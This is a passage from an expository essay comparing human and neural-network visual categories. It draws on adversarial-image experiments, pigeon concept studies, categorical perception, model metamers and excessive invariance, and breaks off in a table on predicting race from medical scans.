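Another way to look for common ground is to ask whether people can work out why a network gave a strange answer. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments with 1,800 people recruited online and set no time limit. In most of the experiments, people guessed which label a machine had given to a picture. Many of the pictures were "fooling" images, patterns generated so that a network confidently labels them as familiar objects. One was a round golden blob that AlexNet labeled a bagel. These images have no original to compare them with, so no perturbation budget applies.

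The other stimuli had visible alterations. They were handwritten digits with up to 14 per cent of their pixels changed, photographs with about 2 per cent of their pixels changed near a corner, and images of computer-generated objects with misleading surface textures. The table gives the average agreement between people and the network, which Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated from the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* The number of people shown is after exclusions.

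| Stimuli and task | People | Chance (%) | Average agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 185 | 50 | 74.2 |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 181 | 50 | 61.6 |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's label from 48 | 161 | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" with 48 labels | 174 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| Images like television static, match one of eight to a label | 167 | 12.5 | 29.0 |
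| Altered digits, nine options | 164 | 11.1 | 16.0 |
| Photographs altered near a corner, two options | 195 | 50 | 73.5 |
| Objects with misleading textures, two options | 368 | 50 | 59.6 |

People did better than chance in every experiment, and it made little difference whether they were guessing the machine's label or naming the picture themselves. Zhou and Firestone conclude that people and networks can use some of the same features. They also think that strange labels may be weaker evidence about a network's categories than they seem. People distinguish between what something resembles and what it appears to be. A cloud can resemble a dog without appearing to be one. A classifier cannot express this distinction because it has to choose from its list of labels.

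On this account, the network may label the golden blob "bagel" because that is the closest match among its labels. It could do so with high confidence, because it divides its confidence among a fixed list of labels that does not include "a blob that looks like a bagel". This is a good reason not to infer from the label alone that the network has an alien category of bagels. But the account does not explain why a faint perturbation should make "gibbon" a better match than "panda" when the picture still clearly shows a panda.

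Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that people could see a gibbon in that picture, even if forced to choose. They suggest that the reason may be the limits of human eyesight rather than a difference in how people and networks classify objects. Some perturbations are too small to change any pixel on a monitor, so people see the same image on the screen with or without them. If they are right, we can learn little from the faintest perturbations about whether human and machine categories differ.

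### How agreement depends on the options

Dujmović and colleagues argue that the agreement is weaker than these results suggest. Zhou and Firestone had reported that 88 per cent of people choosing from 48 labels agreed with the machine at above-chance rates. But two matches in 48 were enough to count as agreement, and half of the people with exactly one match were counted too. By this measure, about 45 per cent of people choosing labels at random would agree with the machine. Across the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants matched the machine on at least half of the images.

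Another experiment tested whether people recognised the network's label or just eliminated implausible ones. One fooling image contained a bright orange curve, which a network called a volcano. With random alternatives, "volcano" might be the only label that fits. In the harder version, the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all have a similar feature. In each version, 100 people viewed ten images and chose from four labels for each, so chance agreement was 25 per cent. Average agreement with the network was 49.8 per cent with random alternatives and 28.5 per cent with the competing ones. The effect sizes, measured against chance, were 1.54 and 0.30.

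The network had chosen "volcano" with more than 99 per cent confidence from 1,000 labels that included all of these alternatives. So even if people and the network both responded to the orange curve, only the network could identify a volcano from it. Zhou and Firestone had already addressed part of this objection by asking people to choose between the network's first and second choices, and people still picked the first 61.6 per cent of the time. Dujmović and colleagues answer that a network's second choice need not be the alternative people find most tempting.

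The competing labels are open to criticism too, because the experimenters chose them by eye to fit features of each image. This makes agreement harder than it would be with neutral labels. But a network that identifies volcanoes as people do should still help predict which of four plausible labels people will choose, and this network barely helped.

Other experiments by Dujmović and colleagues found no agreement between people and networks. They generated new images that looked like television static for two networks, then asked people which of three best matched a label. People performed at chance and did not do reliably better on any single image. Another experiment used images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way, and people fell below chance when the other options shared visible features with the image. Patterns that many networks respond to are therefore not always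 meaningful to people.

They also reject poor eyesight as the main explanation. The same method generated some images that people could interpret and others that they could not, and there was no sign that only the second group depended on invisible detail. Other attacks change an object's colour or pose, which people can see but disregard. Their argument is strongest for these visible patterns and weaker for perturbations of one or two levels, where a person may receive much less of the signal than the network does.

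The objection about labels applies less to the experiments with unlimited time, because each pair of altered copies came from the same original and people's choices changed with the question. These experiments are better evidence of a shared response, though a much smaller one.

### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

People can respond strongly to perturbations of limited size from some networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 with ones from adversarially trained versions. They recruited 119 people, showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, and then asked for a choice from nine classes, such as dog, bird or crab. Chance accuracy was therefore about 11 per cent.

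Gaziv and colleagues focused on Euclidean budgets of up to 30, although they also generated pictures with larger ones. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130, and random noise of up to 30 does not usually prevent people from recognising an object. Perturbations from the ordinary network had very little effect on people's answers in this range. With the most effective adversarially trained network and a budget of 30, people failed to choose the original class about 90 per cent of the time. When the perturbation targeted a particular class, people chose that class about 60 per cent of the time. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the target class, within the same budget, had almost no effect.

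A budget of 30 allows a change that is small compared with the difference between two photographs, but not faint. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes every colour value by about 20 levels out of 255, which is more than the largest budget in the experiments with unlimited time. Smaller changes could still have some effect. With the most effective network, people chose the target class more than 10 per cent of the time once the budget reached about 9, or six levels if spread evenly.

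Adversarial training probably makes such a difference because a successful attack on the resulting network has to alter more robust features, which people are more likely to see. People's answers then change because the picture now contains visible signs of another class. *L-WISE* (2024) used a related method to strengthen the visual signs of the correct class in pictures for people who were learning to recognise it, and one enhanced picture gained what looked like a whole extra antelope.

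These results undermine the assumption that changes within a small numerical budget cannot affect how people categorize things, which matters for how researchers choose such budgets. They do not show that people share the sensitivity of ordinary networks. At the same budget, people changed their answers for one kind of perturbation but hardly at all for the other, so much of what affects the ordinary network seems to have little effect on people.

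The ordinary network had almost no effect, but this is still compatible with the small biases that Veerabadran and colleagues found. They computed their perturbations on six networks at once and asked people to compare two copies of one picture, while Gaziv and colleagues used a single guide network and asked people to classify one picture. A faint hint of "cat" can determine which of two nearly identical pictures of a vase people choose without changing what anyone says the picture shows.

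More recent work also finds that adversarial training brings networks closer to people in some respects. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) tested pictures that, much like model metamers, differ greatly but leave part of a network's response unchanged. People classified these pictures better when they came from an adversarially trained network. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) used brain-imaging data and reports that adversarially trained networks were also better models of brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. Most of its analyses used perturbations that people could not detect in a pilot experiment. However, it tested these perturbations on models of the brain, and notes that their effect on real brain responses is unknown.

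But a network can resist perturbations without sorting pictures as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared four recent robust networks with the judgements of 60 people. Agreement ranged from 48.6 to 51.3 per cent, where chance was 50. Other participants' answers predicted an individual's answer at least 85 per cent of the time, so people were not simply guessing. The pictures came from pairs of networks, and the four scores average exactly 50 per cent, as they would have to if the two networks in a pair gave different answers to every picture. In that case, the scores would measure agreement on pictures intended to divide the networks, and agreement could be much higher on ordinary photographs.

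### Shapes hidden in the noise

A perturbation computed on one network usually looks like noise. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that it also contains fragments of recognisable objects, which other networks' perturbations would help to complete. They took 270 networks and computed ten perturbations on each for every picture, adding a little random noise to the picture each time. They then averaged the results:

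$$V(x) = \frac{1}{270 \times 10} \sum_{i=1}^{270} \sum_{j=1}^{10} V_i(x + N_{ij}) .$$

Here *V_i* is the perturbation computed on network *i*, and *N_ij* is the added noise. Averaging preserves what the networks' perturbations have in common, while unrelated noise mostly cancels out. If the noise in the perturbations is independent across networks, averaging over 270 networks makes it about 16 times weaker.

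The averaged perturbations showed shapes such as the outline of a shark. Menn and colleagues magnified 200 of them, without the original photographs, and divided them into four groups. Twelve people labelled each group, choosing from 20 classes. Average accuracy, excluding the best and worst score in each group, was 80.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. The paper reports no time limit for labelling. The method for making the perturbations limited each change to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five levels out of 255, before magnification.

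The recognisable shapes were also effective at fooling networks. At equal strength, averaged perturbations lowered the accuracy of four test networks from 81.8 to 13.2 per cent, while perturbations from a single network lowered it to 63.3 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), found that random noise of the same size had no such effect. When Menn and colleagues kept only the part of the perturbation that covered the object, accuracy still fell to between 32 and 37 per cent. The part covering the background was larger but much less effective.

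These attacks only had to make the network misclassify the photograph into any wrong class, and the correct answer in the human test was the class of the original photograph. People who saw a shark in the perturbation were seeing a faint negative of the real shark, which weakens the shark's outline when added to the photograph. The result shows that networks rely partly on shapes that people also use, but it does not show that people could find a gibbon in a perturbation that makes a network classify an image as a gibbon.

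Signs of the target class did appear when it was similar to the original class. A perturbation that changed the label from Siamese cat to tiger made the fur more orange and strengthened the stripes. For less similar classes, such as a car and a snake, the perturbations differed between networks and tended to cancel out when averaged. Averaging also removes whatever is specific to each network, so it cannot show how much of a single network's response depends on shapes that people would recognise.

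### What a small bias can reveal

People and networks differ greatly in how strongly they respond. One way to compare them is to suppose that someone choosing the more cat-like copy compares two amounts of evidence, with some random noise in the comparison. If the perturbation adds an average advantage of Δ to one copy, and the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability of choosing that copy is

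$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right) ,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 52 per cent that Veerabadran and colleagues found for people at a budget of 2 corresponds to an advantage of about 0.05 standard deviations. The network's 85.3 per cent corresponds to about 1.05, which is roughly 20 times as much. A network gives the same answer every time, so in its case the noise represents variation between pictures. The figure is only a rough comparison, but the task was the same for both, so the gap can't be due to people having an easier or harder question.

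Some of the gap may come from lapses of attention, which pull people's choices towards 50 per cent. Veerabadran and colleagues think other differences matter more. People learn from richer experience than a collection of photographs, use vision for many purposes besides naming objects, and represent scenes in three dimensions. Their brains also have extensive feedback connections, which common image networks lack. Networks have become more robust in studies that added features of this kind, which supports the idea that people and ordinary networks may weight the same faint evidence very differently.

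But the small bias in people has another possible explanation. A perturbation may contain several patterns that affect only networks, along with a few faint edges or changes of colour that affect people too. People could be fairly sensitive to these features and completely insensitive to everything else. This would produce the same 52 per cent, but we would learn almost nothing from it about the patterns responsible for most of the network's response. The weak effect of single-network perturbations on people fits this explanation, as does people's preference for perturbations with stronger edges.

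Newer systems called vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, are also vulnerable to faint changes. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) investigates attacks that substitute a chosen meaning within a budget of 4/255, and *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) describes earlier work in which imperceptible background noise changed a model's answer. At similar budgets, people showed a small bias towards the answers of image classifiers, but this does not show whether they would also lean towards those of a vision-language model.

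Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool one network but almost no others, could help to separate the two explanations. An experimenter could show people two copies of an image, one with such a perturbation and one with an ordinary perturbation of the same size, and ask which looks more like the target class. If only the perturbations that transfer between networks sway people's choices, their bias probably comes from what the networks have in common. If perturbations that don't transfer also sway them, it would be much harder to dismiss a network's responses to those perturbations as errors peculiar to that network.

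## Whether telling stimuli apart is enough for a category

When people in the experiments of Veerabadran and colleagues picked the more cat-like of two altered vases, they showed that they could barely tell the vases apart. This does not show that they had a separate category for each vase. Likewise, a network that changes its answer after a faint perturbation has told two pictures apart, but it takes more evidence to show that a category caused the change. Psychologists who study animals have long faced this problem, because a pigeon cannot explain why it pecks at one picture and ignores another.

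### Pigeons that sort photographs

Pusch, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*, distinguish discrimination, or telling stimuli apart, from generalisation, in which an animal responds the same way to different stimuli because it detects a similarity between them. Categorisation requires both, and it must extend to stimuli the animal has never seen. They call the test with new stimuli the hallmark of category learning, because an animal that has only memorised its training pictures will fail it.

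Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable ran an influential test of this kind in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (1976). Each of eleven pigeons learned to pick out photographs of either trees, water or one particular woman. In each session a pigeon saw 80 slides, about half of which showed its target. Pecking a key sometimes earned food during those slides but never during the others. After about 75 sessions, the experimenters ran ten sessions with only new photographs.

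Each pigeon's score was the estimated probability that it would peck faster at a picture showing trees, water or the woman, depending on the experiment, than at a picture without them. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On new photographs the pigeons averaged 0.85 for trees and 0.79 each for water and the woman, about as well as in training. Many of the photographs were difficult. Some trees were distant or half hidden, and "water" included both the Atlantic seen from the air and small puddles. At least three of the four birds in the tree experiment correctly classed a stalk of celery as not a tree, although it was green and leafy.

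The pigeons might still have relied on an accidental signal from the equipment, such as a flicker of light or the sound of a switch. To check, the experimenters picked two sets of new photographs, one that people would find easy and one that they would find hard. With the hard set, nine of the eleven birds did little or no better than chance. Such a signal should have worked equally well for both sets, so most of the birds must have been using something visible in the pictures. Herrnstein and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the birds' classes were "at least correlated" with human ones.

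Herrnstein and colleagues could not find any feature that all the trees shared. The pigeons did not need to see anything green, leafy, woody or branching to treat a picture as a tree, and many pictures without trees contained all of these. They therefore compare the pigeons' category to what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance, in which members share overlapping features but no single feature is common to all. Pusch and colleagues describe a later model that only treats each feature as partial evidence for a category and gives more weight to features that predict a reward. The model reproduces most of what pigeons do in such experiments, and an image classifier trained on labels works in a broadly similar way.

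### What sorting leaves open

Many researchers cited the experiment as proof that pigeons have concepts. Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, object that sorting is not enough. Someone could learn to pick distributors out of a pile of car-engine parts by shape, without knowing what a distributor does. We would not say this person has the concept of a distributor. A person who knows what a distributor does could recognise one with an unfamiliar shape and might reject a useless part that merely looks like one.

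Allen and Hauser distinguish recognising an X from recognising something *as* an X. To recognise an X, an animal only has to sort Xs from everything else, and it may do so using a property that Xs just happen to have. For example, Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) found that pigeons correctly sorted drawings of birds and mammals mainly by the direction the figure's body pointed.

Allen and Hauser hold that recognising something as an X requires a representation that goes beyond the features used to identify it. A network trained only on pictures and labels would probably fail this standard for pandas as well as gibbons, so applying it would not show what is special about adversarial examples. Pusch and colleagues set a weaker standard for perceptual categories, which group stimuli by physical similarity. They reserve "concept" for groupings whose members need not look alike, such as objects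 with the same function. The dispute over adversarial examples is about perceptual categories, so a network does not have to know what a gibbon is to have the relevant kind of category.

Allen and Hauser's objection still applies to perceptual categories in one respect. Accurate sorting of ordinary pictures does not reveal which property an animal or a network uses, so experimenters need pictures that have one candidate property without the others. An adversarial example is such a picture, because it combines a visible panda with a faint pattern that pushes the network towards the label "gibbon". But Allen and Hauser also point out that nobody tested the pigeons on accurate models of trees, and they do not think that mistakes outside an animal's normal experience count against its having a category. By the same reasoning, a network that mislabels an altered panda may still have a panda category.

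The test with new stimuli separates the kinds of perturbation described earlier. In the fixed-shift experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, the patterns a network learned from perturbations extended to new, unaltered pictures. Crawford and colleagues found that perturbations made by Nakkiran's method taught a network almost nothing about new pictures. The attacked network had distinguished the perturbed pictures from their originals just as sharply, but its response did not reflect any pattern that recurs elsewhere. Telling stimuli apart is therefore not enough for a category, even by the standard that pigeons meet.

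However, passing the test does not show that the category is the network's own. Ilyas and colleagues scored the new pictures by human labels, so their network succeeded by classifying cat pictures as cats. To show that a network has its own category, researchers would need evidence of a grouping that people did not supply.

Research on animals suggests looking for such evidence in how easily an animal learns a grouping, which may reveal how it already sorts the world. Pusch and colleagues report that pigeons can learn arbitrary groups of pictures, but far more slowly than groups whose members look alike. With rotated three-dimensional shapes, pigeons could not learn the arbitrary groups at all, possibly because those groups cut across the shapes the birds could see. Dittrich and Adam (2010) note that Herrnstein and Loveland had drawn the same conclusion from ease of learning in 1964. When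 their pigeons quickly learned to pick out photographs of people, Herrnstein and Loveland suggested that the birds already had the category before training.

Another method is to train a response to some pictures and see which other pictures produce it. *Mechanisms of object recognition* describes an experiment in which Astley and Wasserman rewarded pigeons for pecking at photographs from one category and also showed them photographs that never earned a reward. At first the pigeons also pecked at unrewarded photographs from the same category, but this gradually faded with experience. This early pecking is good evidence of how the birds already grouped the pictures, because the experimenters had not trained it.

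### Better discrimination across a boundary

Research on speech shows that learning a category can change how well people tell things apart. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, describe a 1957 experiment in which Liberman and colleagues made synthetic syllables that changed in equal physical steps from "ba" to "da". American English speakers were better at telling a "ba" from a "da" than at telling two versions of "ba" apart, even when the physical difference was the same. Speakers of other languages show this effect, called categorical perception, at the boundaries between their own speech sounds. Researchers have also found it for musical intervals, colours between blue and green, and faces that morph from Kennedy to Clinton.

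Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal explain the effect as an efficient use of limited sensitivity. Far inside a category, small differences do not affect the right label, so there is little reason to register them. Near a boundary, a small difference may decide the label. For a brain or network with many coding cells, they express the cost of a poor code as

$$C = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\left[\, F_{\text{cat}}(x) \,/\, F_{\text{code}}(x) \,\right] .$$

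*x* is the stimulus, and 𝔼 is the average over all stimuli, weighted by how common they are. *F*_cat measures how quickly the probability of each category changes as the stimulus changes, and *F*_code measures how quickly the internal activity changes. The expression is large when the category probabilities change quickly but the activity does not.

Suppose half of all stimuli lie near a boundary, where *F*_cat is 9, and half lie well inside a category, where it is 1. If *F*_code is 2 everywhere, the cost is 1.25. Moving some sensitivity to the boundary, so that *F*_code is 3 there and 1 elsewhere, lowers the cost to 1. An observer's ability to tell two nearby stimuli apart grows with the square root of *F*_code, so two stimuli the same distance apart would be about 1.7 times as easy to distinguish near the boundary as inside a category.

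To test for categorical perception in networks, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal made series of pictures that changed smoothly from one class to another, using handwritten digits, photographs of cats and dogs, and ImageNet. They then measured how far a layer's activations moved between neighbouring pictures. After training, the activations moved further near the boundary than inside a class. This effect was stronger in deeper layers, and might be absent in the first layer even when the last was fully categorical. So networks that learn to classify also acquire categorical perception without anyone designing them to have it.

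An experimenter could run the same test on a panda image by adding the perturbation in ten equal steps, then continuing past the altered copy. If the activations change at a steady rate throughout, the network has only placed a label boundary on a continuous range, as with the greys described earlier. If they change mostly where the label switches, the response is categorical. The test would have to use a layer before the output, because converting scores into probabilities flattens differences once a label is nearly certain.

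Even clear evidence of categorical perception would not show whether the category was the model's own or came from people. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's networks learned their boundaries from human labels, and the effect followed from that training. Categorical perception between cats and dogs also does not guarantee stability in other directions. A network can compress differences along a smooth series of images between two photographs and still be very sensitive to a perturbation found by a search.

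The theory helps distinguish two explanations of that sensitivity. By human labels, a faint perturbation does not change what the picture shows, so *F*_cat is close to zero and sensitivity to the perturbation is wasted. But if Ilyas and colleagues are right that faint patterns predict labels in the training data, *F*_cat is high in the direction of those patterns, and a network that learns the data well should be sensitive to them. Nothing in the data gives us a similar reason to expect sensitivity to perturbations that exploit bugs.

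### Making stimuli that a network treats as the same

A category requires a network to group some stimuli together as well as tell others apart, so researchers have to study both. Feather and colleagues studied grouping with model metamers. The name comes from research on human vision, where metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of wavelengths that look like the same colour.

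To make a model metamer, Feather and colleagues first recorded the activations *A* that a natural picture *x* produced at one stage of a network. They then started from random noise *x′* and adjusted it over 24,000 small steps to reduce the mismatch

$$\frac{\| A(x') - A(x) \|}{\| A(x) \|} .$$

The network's weights stayed fixed, and nothing in the procedure pushed the result towards or away from a natural appearance. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original and its activations matched those of the original far better than chance. They estimated chance from a million random pairs of training examples and used three measures of similarity.

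Each stage in these networks receives its information from the stages before it, so if two pictures produce the same activations at one stage, the network cannot tell them apart at any later stage. Their activations at earlier stages may differ. A metamer therefore shows what information the network has discarded by a given stage. This is much stronger evidence of grouping than a shared label, because two pictures can receive the same label for different reasons.

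However, a metamer matches only one photograph. If some noise is a metamer of a photograph of a bear, the network responds to the noise as it does to that photograph, but it may still distinguish both from other photographs of bears. The metamers of one photograph are only a small part of what the network labels a bear.

### Why people had to recognise the metamers

Feather and colleagues asked people to say what each metamer was, rather than whether it looked identical to the original. People can notice a difference using any part of their visual system, including parts not involved in naming objects, whereas most of these networks had learned a single task. A network could therefore ignore the same things people ignore when naming objects and still fail a test of exact identity. If a network's groupings match the ones people use to name objects, people should recognise a bear's metamer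 as a bear, even if it looks different from the original.

For pictures, people saw an image followed by a patch of noise and chose one of 16 categories, so chance was 6.25 per cent. For sounds, they heard a two-second clip and typed the word spoken at its midpoint from a list of 793, so chance was about 0.13 per cent. The first picture experiment had 22 participants and used five standard networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50. Another 21 people saw metamers from five networks trained on larger collections. The main sound experiment had 20 participants and used two networks.

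People easily recognised metamers from the networks' early stages, which closely resembled the originals. They recognised metamers from later stages less often, and their accuracy on pictures from the last stages was close to chance, although the networks still recognised the metamers as accurately as the originals. Many late-stage pictures looked like noise, and late-stage sounds were also hard to make out. People's wrong answers had no reliable pattern, so the late-stage pictures did not consistently look like some other object.

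People chose from 16 categories, so they could sometimes guess correctly from a badly distorted picture, which makes the networks look somewhat more human than they are. Feather and colleagues also checked whether poor matching could explain the results. The activations usually matched almost perfectly, and small differences in the match did not predict whether people recognised a metamer.

A model can also pass the test without having any categories. A network that returned its input unchanged would do so, because its metamers would be copies of the originals. Feather and colleagues therefore treat a failure as evidence against a model of human perception, while a pass on its own shows little.

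### Networks trained without labels or on perturbed pictures

Training on human labels might have caused the mismatch by rewarding a network for discarding whatever does not help it choose among a fixed list of names. To test this, Feather and colleagues made metamers from four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by matching different views of the same picture. People recognised some of the metamers from intermediate stages more easily than those from comparable supervised networks, but recognition again fell towards chance at the final stages.

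This result matters for the claim that networks have categories of their own, because these networks had no list of classes while they learned their internal descriptions, yet they grouped pictures in ways that people do not. But their designers chose the photographs and decided which changes, such as cropping, the networks should learn to ignore, so the groupings are not wholly independent of people.

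Critics often say that image networks rely too much on texture and too little on shape. Training networks on pictures with altered textures makes them rely more on shape, but Feather and colleagues found that it did not make the networks' metamers easier for people to recognise.

Adversarial training made networks' metamers easier for people to recognise, in both pictures and sounds, although late-stage metamers remained harder to recognise than natural stimuli. For picture networks, training with random perturbations of the same size did not have the same effect.

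Adversarial training makes a network separate fewer of the pictures that people group together. The evidence does not suggest that the network's own groupings become more human for the same reason. Among 25 adversarially trained picture networks, resistance to perturbations correlated only weakly (0.31) with how well people recognised the networks' metamers, and the correlation could have been due to chance. Feather and colleagues also compared two versions of AlexNet that resisted perturbations about equally well. One smoothed its signals before reducing their resolution, and the other began with filters modelled on the visual cortex. People recognised the smoothing network's metamers much more easily.

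Researchers therefore cannot infer how a network groups stimuli from how it separates them. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training a network to resist small perturbations can make it more likely to miss changes that alter what a picture shows.

### Groupings that belong to one network

Other networks might recognise a network's metamers even when people cannot, which would suggest that machines share categories that people lack. Feather and colleagues tested this by giving each network's metamers to all the other networks for the same sense. The other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50, and this was broadly true of metamers from self-supervised networks too. They did better with metamers from adversarially trained networks.

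The metamers that other networks recognised were mostly ones that people recognised too. Across the stages of all the networks, the correlation between human recognition and average recognition by other networks was at least 0.86 for both pictures and sounds. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the mismatch with people comes from invariances specific to individual networks. They think adversarial training removes some of these invariances, because it made the metamers easier for other networks to recognise. New invariances that no other network shared would not have had this effect.

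One could argue that this makes the groupings more truly the network's own, since they can't be copies of human categories or come simply from a pattern in the data that every network learns. A category does not have to be shared to be real. A botanist may sort leaves in a way that no colleague does, and the network's groupings affect its answers whether or not another network groups the stimuli the same way.

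But the botanist can apply her private category to new leaves, and she may learn something else about them from it, such as where they grew. The network's grouping may not be useful in this way, because nothing follows about a bear or a patch of noise from the fact that a network groups them together. Feather and colleagues point out that current networks have so many adjustable weights that training selects one of many functions that fit the data. These functions can agree on natural pictures and differ almost anywhere else. Noise rarely resembles anything in the training set, so the network's response to it may only reflect which function training happened to select.

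Perturbations, by contrast, often transfer between networks, so networks share part of what makes them separate pictures that people group. Their late-stage metamers mostly do not transfer, so they share much less of what makes them group pictures that people separate. For image networks to have an alien category in common, they would need to share both the separating and the grouping, and the evidence for shared grouping is weak. The metamers support only the narrower claim that each network extends its classes beyond natural pictures in its own way.

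People might have private groupings too, but nobody can check by making metamers for an individual human brain, because the procedure requires access to all its responses. If each person had such groupings, they would be a normal part of recognition rather than a peculiarity of machines. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and design changes greatly reduced the private groupings in networks, so a system can recognise objects without having so many. That result does not show that people have avoided them.

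Feather and colleagues also suggest that brains may not discard information the way these networks do. A brain could keep both an object's identity and its position by representing them separately. People could then put two views of a panda in the same category and still notice the differences between them. If so, a category does not require identical internal responses, and late-stage metamers test for something stricter than grouping by kind.

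### Changing the content while the output stays the same

Feather and colleagues accepted any input their search found that the network could not distinguish from the original. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, instead chose what the new picture should show. They built a network that can be run backwards to recover the input exactly from its final numbers. Its top answer was wrong for 29.5 per cent of ImageNet pictures, compared with 30.4 per cent for a standard ResNet-18.

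The network's final numbers fall into two parts. The scores for the 1,000 classes, *z*_s, determine the answer, and the network ignores the remaining numbers, *z*_n, when it classifies. Jacobsen and colleagues took the scores from one photograph and the remaining numbers from another, and ran the network backwards:

$$x^{*} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n) .$$

The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. Almost any content could go with any set of scores. A search on an ordinary ResNet-152 produced the same kind of picture, with approximately matching scores. Feather and colleagues note that people had judged such pictures only informally, so the human evidence is weaker than for metamers. But the content changes so much that this is unlikely to affect the conclusion.

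Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance, and they blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for giving the right label but not for using all the evidence. Suppose every bird in the training set has both a beak and feathers. A network that checks only for beaks will label them all correctly, so training will do little to make it learn about feathers. It will give the same answer if someone removes the feathers and leaves the beak. Jacobsen and colleagues propose a training method that penalises the network if the numbers it ignores can still predict the label.

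Their reversible network is a clear case of discrimination without a matching category. It cannot lose information, so any two different pictures produce different final numbers. But its answers depend on only 1,000 of those numbers, and pictures with nothing visible in common can share all 1,000. Such pictures form an equivalence class, but it would be odd to call it a perceptual category, because its members need not resemble one another in any other way.

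### Testing separation and grouping together

None of these experiments tests both halves of a category on the same adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues came close when they trained a new network on perturbed pictures and found that it recognised unaltered ones. This shows what a new network can learn from the perturbations, but the attacked network may have grouped the pictures differently.

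A more direct test would borrow Astley and Wasserman's method. An experimenter could perturb many photographs of pandas towards "gibbon" and train a simple classifier on the attacked network's activations, keeping the network's weights fixed. The classifier would learn to answer "A" for these pandas and "B" for both unaltered pandas and pandas with equally large perturbations towards other classes, so that it could not succeed just by detecting alterations. The experimenter would then test the classifier, without further training, on buses perturbed towards "gibbon" and on real gibbons.

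The activations would have to come from well before the output. Near the end of the network, the classifier could reuse the weights that already produce the label "gibbon", and the test would only confirm that the pictures share a label. The experimenter could also add each perturbation in equal steps and check whether the activations at that earlier stage change most at the boundary.

If the classifier separates the training pictures reliably, the results on new pictures would distinguish several possibilities:

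| New pictures that get the answer "A" | What this would suggest about the network |
|---|---|
| Neither perturbed buses nor real gibbons | It tells the perturbed pandas apart from other pandas but does not group them with these other pictures |
| Perturbed buses only | It groups pictures by a pattern that real gibbons lack |
| Both | It groups the perturbed pictures with a class that people also use |
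| Real gibbons only | The perturbed pandas share something with gibbons that does not carry over to buses |

The pigeon experiments suggest also training the classifier on random groups of the same pictures, as a control. If it learns those just as easily, its success on the original groups is little evidence of how the network already sorts the pictures. Repeating the test on separately trained networks would show whether a grouping is specific to one network or recurs in many.

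The strongest evidence that the network has a category of its own would be a grouping that includes both perturbed images of buses and new, unaltered photographs that people would not group together, but excludes real gibbons. Without the unaltered photographs, the grouping might contain only pictures that someone had altered to produce it.

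## Whether the model has new categories or new cues to human ones

A dog can find its owner by smell in a dark room full of people. It uses a cue that people lack to recognise someone whom the owner's friends know by face and voice. Another dog might respond in the same way to everyone who has handled fish that day. If its owner is a fishmonger, it will also find the right person in most rooms, but it groups people in a way that its owner may never have thought of.

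To tell whether a dog is looking for its owner or for fish, someone has to separate the smell from the person, perhaps by having a stranger wear the owner's unwashed coat, which smells of fish. A dog looking for its owner might run up to the stranger but lose interest on hearing the wrong voice, because it used the smell only as evidence of who was there. A dog looking for fish would have no reason to lose interest. Similarly, a network that answers "gibbon" when a picture contains a faint pattern could be using the pattern as evidence of a gibbon, or it could be looking for the pattern itself.

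### What the relabelling experiment could find

The relabelled pictures of Ilyas and colleagues gave good evidence of unfamiliar cues to "cat" and "frog". But the experiment could not have detected an unfamiliar class, because both their definition of a useful feature and their test relied on human labels. Suppose a faint pattern occurs in half of all cat photographs and half of all dog photographs. If cats are labelled +1 and dogs −1, the pattern's average agreement with the label is zero, so it is useless by their definition. A network might still group pictures by this pattern, but scoring its answers about cats and dogs would not reveal that. Training on those labels also does little to make a network learn the pattern.

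### Predicting race from medical scans

Medical scans provide a clearer example of a hidden cue to a human category. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured success by the AUC, which is the probability that a network gives a higher score for "Black", say, to a random Black patient than to a random patient of another race. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The networks' AUCs were 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The networks also did well on scans from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data.

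According to the paper, radiologists widely believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from a scan. This belief is weaker evidence than a forced-choice test would be, but there was no known sign of race that an expert would find obvious.

Gichoya and colleagues tried to find the cue by giving models less information. The table shows some of the results for chest X-rays.

| What the model received | AUC |
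|---|---|
| X-rays with bright pixels dimmed to remove bone density | 0.95–0.96 |
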